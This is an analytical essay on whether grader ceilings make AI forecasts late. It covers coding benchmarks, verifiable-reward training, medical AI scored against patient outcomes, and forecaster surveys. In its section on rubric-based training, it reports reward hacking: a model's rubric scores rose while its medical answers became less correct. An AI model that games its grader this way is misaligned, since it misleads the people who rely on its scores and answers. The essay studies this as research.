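Matches against humans stopped being useful for measuring engines soon afterwards. Manheim points out that a grandmaster who keeps losing can't necessarily tell whether the engine is slightly better or far better. Engines could still play one another, and the leading ones now have ratings of roughly 3,600 from such games. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The gap of about 700 points isn't exact, because the two scales come from separate groups of players who hardly ever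 meet. But newer engines keep beating older ones, which shows that engines kept improving long after matches against humans could measure their progress.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

In a contest, a program only has to produce the right output within the limits. Most software must also be written so that other people can read, test and change it later.

METR compared automated tests with human review in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but METR's staff reviewed the work by hand and found none of it ready to merge. It often had too few tests of its own, missing documentation or poor formatting.

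METR's larger 2026 study found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions. This estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only about two thirds of the human-written fixes that their projects had actually adopted. Dong and colleagues' stricter tests removed less than a fifth of the median system's passing solutions. The studies used different samples, but the comparison suggests that better tests would close only part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, because many of the maintainers' objections concern quality that no test measures.

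Whether this gap is growing matters most for forecasts. METR's best estimate was that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forecasts that extrapolate the test score will predict progress too early, not too late as the ceiling argument implies.

### Whether progress slows at the human level

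The ceiling argument holds only if systems keep improving after they pass the experts. If they usually slowed down at that point, a flat score would often be accurate. Programming contests are a good way to check this because their graders don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | OpenAI at the 49th percentile | OpenAI at the 98th percentile | Nvidia 37 points above the best human |
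| AtCoder heuristic final | no comparable result | OpenAI second, with the winner scoring 9.5% more | OpenAI first by a wide margin |
| AtCoder algorithm final | no comparable result | OpenAI's models not good enough to compete | OpenAI first with full marks |

The IOI percentiles are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, because a percentile can't go above 100. If contestants' skill follows a bell curve, the 49th percentile is about average and the 98th is about 2.1 standard deviations above it. In 2026, the top twelfth of contestants scored at least 361 points and the best of nearly 400 scored 498, so one standard deviation is about 96 points near the top. Nvidia's 535 points would then be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. By this rough measure, AI gained about 2.1 standard deviations in the first year and 1.1 in the second.

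That could be a slowdown, but the second figure compares Nvidia's system with OpenAI's from the year before, and Nvidia didn't have the strongest model available. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and Nvidia's competition model scored 59.4%. The AtCoder results compare OpenAI's systems with its own earlier ones, and they look more like a jump. In one year, OpenAI went from a narrow loss to a wide win in one division, and from being too weak to enter to earning full marks in the other.

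None of this suggests that AI stalls at the human level in programming. It is less clear whether the pace of progress stayed steady or increased, because each contest gives one result a year, the problems are new each time, and companies rarely disclose their computing budgets.

The time computers take to pull ahead of the best humans also differs greatly between fields. In chess, they took eight or nine years to go from their first match win over a world champion to a clear lead. In AtCoder's heuristic final, AI went in one year from a narrow loss to a win that the best human thought would take days to match. If a field changes as slowly as chess did, people who rely on expert graders would have years to notice that the experts were falling behind. If progress is as fast as it was at AtCoder, expert-written answers could be adequate when a benchmark comes out and too weak for the best systems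 a year later.

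## Whether gains in checkable fields imply hidden gains elsewhere

AI systems have beaten the best humans at programming contests and solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. In both fields, a program can check the work. AI has no comparable record in law, medicine, business strategy or writing. It may have made similar progress there that graders can't see. Or it may have improved so much in mathematics and programming because programs can check the work, in which case there is little reason to expect similar gains in the other fields.

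Ordinary test scores can't show whether gains in checkable fields come with hidden gains elsewhere, because scores would be high in checkable fields and unclear in the rest either way. Better evidence comes from training a model only on checkable tasks and then testing it on other work, and from fields where the right answer emerges later.

### Why checkable tasks are easier to train on

Developers train models on checkable tasks by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward:

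1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that the word choices in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

In the version that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use, step 3 is:

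$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training favours or discourages it. If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose the eight answers are legal arguments, and one is better than the grader can recognise. If it gets the same mark as the good ones, training doesn't favour it over them. If the grader marks it as wrong, training makes such arguments rarer. A grader ceiling can therefore hold back true capability as well as the score. This is a serious problem for the argument that progress is hidden, because graders who would miss superhuman legal work would also fail to reward it in training.

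Grading also takes much longer when a person has to do it. In one small experiment described below, a program graded about 61,000 answers to maths problems during a training run that took 2.6 hours. A lawyer would need about five working years to grade the same number of legal answers at ten minutes each.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. Wei expected AI to solve, within a few years, every solvable problem with all five properties, and to end up with a "jagged edge", much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

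Wei's main evidence is that AI had solved most of the benchmarks proposed by then, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that a hard-to-verify benchmark is unlikely to become popular. These benchmarks therefore include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so they can't show that AI does worse on such tasks.

### Failures on simple tasks

Models can also be uneven within checkable tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat.

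With four variants and four attempts at each, that standard requires 16 right answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text.

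Models that can help prove famous theorems still miscount mugs, which is evidence against the idea that skill spreads evenly. It doesn't support the verifier's rule, though, because the number of mugs is as easy to check as the answer to a maths problem. Kelly and colleagues built each group of prompts from a seed prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the results overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

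### What training on mathematics does for other work

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared models trained mainly on mathematics with models they had trained on ordinary user requests. The models trained on user requests scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across three chat tests and one creative writing test. That suggests mathematical training doesn't carry over well to chat and creative writing, but the models had different training histories, which could explain part of the gap.

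In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty by training copies of the same four-billion-parameter model in the same way, on 5,000 prompts each. Only the prompts and the source of the reward differed. A program checked the final answers to maths problems against an answer key, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored whole replies to chat requests.

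| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Skills learned on checkable tasks can clearly help with judged ones. Training on maths alone produced a gain 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. On both chat benchmarks, an AI judge compares the model's replies with another model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

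However, the benefit seems to level off. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two chat tests. A second AI judge gave lower scores overall but in the same order, with AlpacaEval scores of 8.9% after maths training and 21.9% after chat training.

These results are limited evidence about leading models. Yin and colleagues started with a model that had learned to predict text but not to hold a conversation, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer requests. Chat training also improved maths almost as much as maths training did, and 1,000 chat prompts produced most of that improvement. Training on this scale may mostly bring out abilities the model already had, and the results can't show what carries over from the much larger training runs behind superhuman mathematics.

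The gains were also visible, since AI judges gave credit for them. Progress would be hidden only if training on checkable tasks lifted a model above the level that graders of judged work can recognise, and this model was far below that level.

Carry-over also depends on how developers train the model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on maths problems. Rewarding right answers raised its maths average from 27.7% to 53.8%, and its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. About 60% of the second gain came from one conversational question-answering test, while instruction-following barely changed. When they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its average on the same four tests fell to 29.0% or lower. All of these tests have right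 answers, so they measure carry-over to other subjects but not to work that graders must judge.

A more recent experiment found smaller effects. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to use textbooks while proving theorems. The model gained 1.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a search test. It also gained 2.3 points on CL-bench, whose tasks include applying systems of rules and carrying out procedures, although it got worse at the procedures. Models trained on the same kind of proofs, but with fixed reading material, scored below the original model on the search test.

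### Training on judged work

Developers can also train models directly on judged work instead of relying on gains to carry over from checkable fields. An AI judge can score a story or a medical answer against a rubric within seconds, and training can use that score as a reward. However, the reward may not track quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained without a reliable check on their writing tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

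Motwani and colleagues partly got around this by using the model as its own judge. Picking the better of two stories is easier than writing a good one, so even a weak writer can provide a useful signal. An untrained copy of the model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot, and the researchers added another criterion every 100 training steps. Three professional annotators then each made 500 comparisons between stories from the trained and original models, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time.

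That is a real improvement in work judged by people. But the trained model still lost to larger ones, so training had moved it towards a level that other models had already reached. It won 40.0% of comparisons with a model twice its size and 27.9% with one more than three times its size, up from 12.1% and 1.8% before training.

Motwani and colleagues also found that when they trained the model with a fixed rubric, its reward kept climbing but its stories did not consistently improve. When they trained it on a single criterion, it kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

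In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using a rubric for each question and a strong AI grader. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

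The answers' completeness rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but their factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. A doctor who can list the facts an answer should contain still can't list every way it might mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether three stronger judges agreed with the rubric items a grader newly credited during training. With the weak grader, all three judges rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Undeserved credit that grows during training, as it did with the weak grader, makes forecasts too early.

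All the judges in that study were AI models, and doctors might have valued the extra completeness more. Still, the study casts doubt on another of Motwani and colleagues' results, a 14.6% improvement on the rubric-graded HealthBench. Such a score can rise while the answers get worse, so their fiction result, which comes from human readers, is better evidence that rubric training works.

Rubrics weaken the claim that only checkable fields can benefit from intensive training, but they don't make hidden gains much more likely. Training rewards what the rubric covers and its grader can detect, so any ability beyond that would be a by-product.

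### Physics as a test

Physics lies between mathematics and judged work. Many of its questions have a final answer, but an expert has to confirm that the question makes sense and the answer is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* points out that physicists also need skills beyond mathematics, such as simplifying a real situation and choosing suitable assumptions. If mathematical ability carries over, models should do nearly as well in physics as in mathematics once experts correct the marking; otherwise, their low physics scores should remain.

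The best model reached around 90% on five of the six re-marked tests, as people who believe that gains in checkable fields carry over to others predicted. But the verifier's rule also predicts strong results on questions with a final answer, because developers can train on such questions directly. The re-marked tests therefore can't show which view is right. Open research problems would be a better test, because developers have no answer key for them to train on.

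### Medicine scored by what happened to patients

Researchers often score medical AI by whether it agrees with doctors. For example, *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's recommendations with the decisions of intensive care physicians. A system loses points on such a test when it avoids a doctor's mistake.

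A study of pancreatic cancer shows how much this choice can matter. Mayo Clinic built a system called REDMOD that looks for early signs of the disease on CT scans. The researchers collected scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, from patients who were diagnosed three months to about three years later. The comparison group was 1,243 similar patients who hadn't developed the disease up to three years later, according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*.

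The AI model REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, while two radiologists who examined scans for the study caught 38.9%. The median scan was taken 475 days before diagnosis. This is very close to Manheim's imagined cancer-scan example, since anyone grading against the original readings would have marked every one of these detections wrong.

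REDMOD also raised false alarms on 18.9% of scans from people who stayed free of the disease. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 have early pancreatic cancer. REDMOD would find 73 of them and wrongly flag about 18,900 other people, so it would flag roughly 260 people for every cancer it found. A reader who flags more scans will also find more cancers, so the detection rates alone exaggerate REDMOD's advantage if the radiologists raised fewer false alarms. The ASCO Post's *AI model enables earlier detection of pancreatic cancer on routine CT scans* reports that the researchers next want to test REDMOD on new patients at high risk.

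This result supports both sides. It shows that experts' opinions can hide superhuman performance in medicine. But REDMOD learned from old scans whose outcomes were already known, so the researchers could check each prediction at once instead of waiting years for a diagnosis, which would have made training far too slow. Wei describes other tasks where work done in advance, such as writing an answer key, also makes later checks quick. REDMOD's success therefore came from training on checkable outcomes, and it doesn't show that a chatbot has picked up similar skills unnoticed.

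General-purpose models are a better test of that. If their abilities carry over, they should predict patients' outcomes better than doctors, and at least as well as programs trained on outcomes. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with such programs at predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The language models did only moderately well, and their predictions varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers advised caution in treating them as estimates of risk.

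Other results are more favourable. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025) describes a study of cardiac arrest patients. Given one patient with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome, GPT-4 would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for doctors' standard scoring formulas. GPT-4 is now very old, and *ClinicRealm* (2026) reports that newer language models are good at predicting deaths and readmissions from clinical notes.

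The evidence from medicine so far favors the verifier's rule, because the clearest superhuman result comes from a system trained on outcomes, while general models seem to perform roughly as well as existing tools. But these studies compare general models with formulas and other software, so they can't show whether the models already beat doctors. Chance also plays a large part in who survives, which limits how well any system can predict survival, so two systems of very different ability could both come close to that limit.

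Similar tests are possible in law and business. Lawyers and AI systems could predict the rulings in pending cases, and managers and AI systems could predict which of two product designs will sell better. In the website experiments described earlier, experts did no better than a coin toss at picking the winning page, so a system that was right 60% of the time would be superhuman, and experts grading its choices would not notice. If abilities carry over from checkable fields, general models should beat the experts on such tests without training on past results. If the verifier's rule is the better guide, they should do so only after training on thousands of past rulings or sales figures.

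## Whether forecasts have been late and whether graders were the cause

Forecasters have often predicted that AI would reach milestones later than it did, though not on every measure. If grader ceilings were the main cause, forecast errors should be larger for work that experts judge than for work that a program scores.

This comparison is hard to make because the experts who judge the work often also decide when AI has reached the milestone. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the question resolves only when more than half of the panel agree that such a system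 exists. The median expert saw an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The answer to a 2022 question depends on one person. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030.

A late forecast can go unnoticed if people are slow to recognize that a milestone has been reached. In the earlier model with a grader ceiling at 4, systems reached the milestone in year 8 and the forecast was year 11.5. If a panel didn't agree until year 11 that they had reached it, the forecast would look half a year late instead of three and a half. If the panel didn't agree until year 13, the forecast would look a year and a half early.

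### The survey of 421 forecasters

AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | What produces the result | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | program measures how well the finished work performs | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
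| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | test programs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | program checks for a hidden piece of text | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | program inspects the finished task | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | program compares answers with experts' key | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | customers' payments | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

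The two largest underestimates were for Cybench and revenue, and neither depends on an expert recognising good work. The median forecaster expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen explanations and found two likely reasons. Some people had assumed the test would be hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

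RE-Bench is the most useful of the five benchmarks for this question because its scale continues above the human level. A score of 0 matches the code the system starts with, 1 matches human experts' solutions, and the theoretical maximum averages about 1.8. The forecast and the result were almost equal, both slightly above the experts' level. This is consistent with forecasts staying accurate when the grader has no ceiling at the human level. However, it is a single result from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

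A flawed grader can distort the record of a forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% seemed too optimistic. Epoch AI doubts that flawed tasks held the score down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the test. If those flaws did lower the best models' scores, 88% might have been a reasonable forecast of what the models could do, and the ceiling would have made it look early.

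The FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the recorded score of 40.7%. Six months later, Epoch AI released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its main tiers. The models may have been better at mathematics than their score suggested, in which case a forecaster who predicted their true capability perfectly would have missed the recorded score.

None of these benchmarks has a human judge, so the survey can't provide the full comparison. Its nearest equivalent to an expert-judged measure was OpenAI's rating of the risks from its models. The ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act autonomously both rose from low to medium, which the median forecaster had given a 60% and a 65% chance respectively. The rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons rose from medium to high, which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance.

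Many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help with weapons to people with only basic training, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could. The respondents' forecast was too low, but grader ceilings don't explain the error well, since OpenAI's evaluators noticed the ability. A company can also raise a risk rating as a precaution, before the danger is confirmed.

Revenue fits the hidden-progress argument better. It has no maximum, and it came in at almost twice the forecast, while most benchmark scores ended close to their forecasts. Perhaps customers were paying for improvements that the benchmarks couldn't record. But revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and how quickly companies adopt new tools. The forecasters also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion a year, when actual revenue at the end of 2024 was running at about $6.4 billion a year.

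Correcting the starting figure removes only part of the error. The forecasts were low mainly because growth sped up. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Extending the 2024 growth rate from the correct starting figure would have produced a forecast of only about $20 billion.

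These forecasters were largely AI Digest readers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they don't represent forecasters in general. A group that expected slower progress might have been late on more of the measures.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 whose participants were much less optimistic about AI. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of whom were subject experts and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

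| Test | Grader | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | answer key | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | answer key | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| MATH (contest problems) | answer key | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | human judges | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were most surprised by the only result that human judges had to grade, as we would expect if graders were the cause. But for graders to be the cause, forecasters must also have been extrapolating from scores that a ceiling had flattened, and there were no such scores in 2022. AI systems were far below the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and the judges had no trouble following their work. The best MMLU score was still rising and was well below the limit set by errors in the answer key.

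Forecasters' failure to extend trends is a more likely cause. Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple formula that continued each trend, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that combining their forecasts beat it either. This weakens the argument that extrapolation makes forecasts late, because people who used their own judgement did no better. However, some of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, which favoured the formula, and the institute doesn't report how the formula did on the AI questions alone.

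The participants overestimated progress in another technology, carbon capture. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low expectations for AI seem to reflect something about AI, or about what they knew of it, rather than a general habit of expecting too little.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

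Programs score the tasks behind METR's time horizon, so if forecasts of it are late too, expert judges can't be the reason.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

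The experts' median implies that time horizons double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run estimate until it updated its tests in January 2026. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found that horizons had been doubling much faster since 2024. The experts therefore seem to have extended the old trend.

For later milestones, the panel expected even slower progress than the old trend. A 1.5-hour horizon that doubles every seven months passes eight hours in September 2027, but the median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

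Cotra's forecast extended the trend and was still late. In January 2026, the best model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In early March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned that forecast and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. The AI Futures Project also reported, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

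Measurement limits contributed to these late forecasts. Going from five hours to a 160-hour working month takes five doublings, which is 35 months at the old pace of one every seven months and 20 months if horizons double every four months. Anyone who relied on METR's old estimate would then have been more than a year late. The old tests had too few long tasks and some flawed ones, so the problem was more a task ceiling than experts' judgement. It isn't clear how much of the change in METR's estimate came from better tasks, because METR also had more data from newer models. When METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points.

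### Cotra's ten predictions

In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions from January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, Cotra had given an easier milestone about an 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance.

| Field | Easier milestone | Status in August | Harder milestone | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
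| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | reached | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | probably reached | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not reached |
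| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal | reached "in spirit" |

Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. A rough count is consistent with that estimate. The probabilities add up to five milestones by the end of December, so one would have expected three by 60% of the way through the period, and AI had reached about four. With so few milestones, one more or one fewer would change the result a lot.

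People who think graders hide progress can point out that the field furthest ahead was mathematics, where a proof checker gives full credit for any correct proof. They think AI may have improved just as much at logistics and film without anyone being able to record it. Those who follow the verifier's rule expect the same pattern, but because developers can train models far more intensively on work that a program can check. Sceptics can add that logistics and video, which lack such checks, showed no unexpected gains.

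The details of the list favour the training explanation. An ordinary person can tell whether a birthday party had enough food, suited the guests' diets and stayed within budget. People would also know if AI agents were organising weddings on their own, and Cotra thinks there is already a commercial incentive to offer this. Agents seem to be unreliable over long projects, and their failures are easy to see.

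Whether AI has reached the mathematics paper milestone can depend on the grader. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a proof checker had confirmed. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves. AI had therefore reached the milestone by the proof checker's standard, but it might not meet a journal referee's standard before the end of the year.

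Cotra also chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI to reach. So the ten predictions probably overstate how far ahead of expectations AI is in messier work.

### Late forecasts without a grader ceiling

A new training method can make a forecast late even if every score is accurate. For example, late in 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. The forecasters and the grader were the same both times, and o3 caused the change.

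In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested whether such jumps had changed the longer trends. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For three of its four measures, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for older models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extended the older line would have fallen further behind each year, even without a grader ceiling.

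The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that give a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

AI may now also be speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

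To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that in October 2025 a milestone was two years away at the old pace. If progress then became $a$ times as fast, the forecast would be late by:

$$\text{years late} = 2 - \frac{2}{a}$$

With $a$ at 1.9, the forecast is eleven months late. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which makes the forecast seven months late. Its lowest estimate, 1.1, makes it about two months late. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that 1.4 is lower than 1.9 either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

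METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. Because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of its unreleased models rule that out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Secrecy about internal models, rather than grader ceilings, hid this progress from forecasters.

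Forecasters also have to decide how long the faster pace will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help from AI a doubled pace requires. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speedup:

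$$2^2 = 4 \quad \text{to} \quad 3^2 = 9$$

So AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because ideas get harder to find over time. For the same reason, help from AI must keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace. Forecasts that extend the recent trend will be too early if that help stops growing, and too late if it grows fast enough to compound. Cotra thinks the natural reading of METR's report is that timelines are shorter than most outside researchers have projected.

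### Forecasts that were too early

Trend-based forecasts can also far exceed what AI does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on AI's work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 100.

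A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so closing it would take a year and a half even if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's tests. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap was widening.

This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if grader ceilings made forecasts late. Forecasts should then be latest for messy work that people have to judge, but they were much too early for this work. The forecasters had extrapolated from scores on well-specified tasks and assumed that the results would carry over. A short horizon means that the models often fail at tasks that staff at the two companies can do themselves. Staff might fail to recognize some superhuman work, but that can hardly explain these failures.

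The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because METR's time horizon describes performance on its own kind of task and was never a prediction about office work. But the comparison is still evidence against using the trend to predict office work.

### Correcting for a known ceiling

Ceilings can still delay a forecast where they exist, and a forecaster who knows about one can correct for it. In the earlier example, a straight line through the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 reached the milestone of 8 three and a half years late. The correction treats each 4 as "at least 4". A line then loses nothing by passing above those points and pays a penalty only for passing below them:

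$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{t=1}^{3}\left(x_t - a - bt\right)^2 + \sum_{t=4}^{6}\max\left(0,\; 4 - a - bt\right)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the score in year $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are the line's starting value and slope. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the line passes through the first three scores and reaches 4, 5 and 6 in the next three years. The penalty is zero, and the line correctly predicts a score of 8 in year 8.

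However, the correct date comes from assuming steady growth, not from the last three scores, which fit very different histories equally well.

| What happens after year 4 | Capability in year 5 | Capability in year 6 | Recorded scores | Year of reaching 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 1 a year | 5 | 6 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| Growth slows to 0.25 a year | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4, 4 | 20 |
| A new method brings a jump | 8 | 8 or more | 4, 4 | 5 |

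The scores would be the same if systems had stopped improving at 4. The correction removes the bias towards late dates, but the forecast should then be a range from year 5 to never. If systems have stalled, someone who applies the correction will wrongly predict a milestone in year 8.

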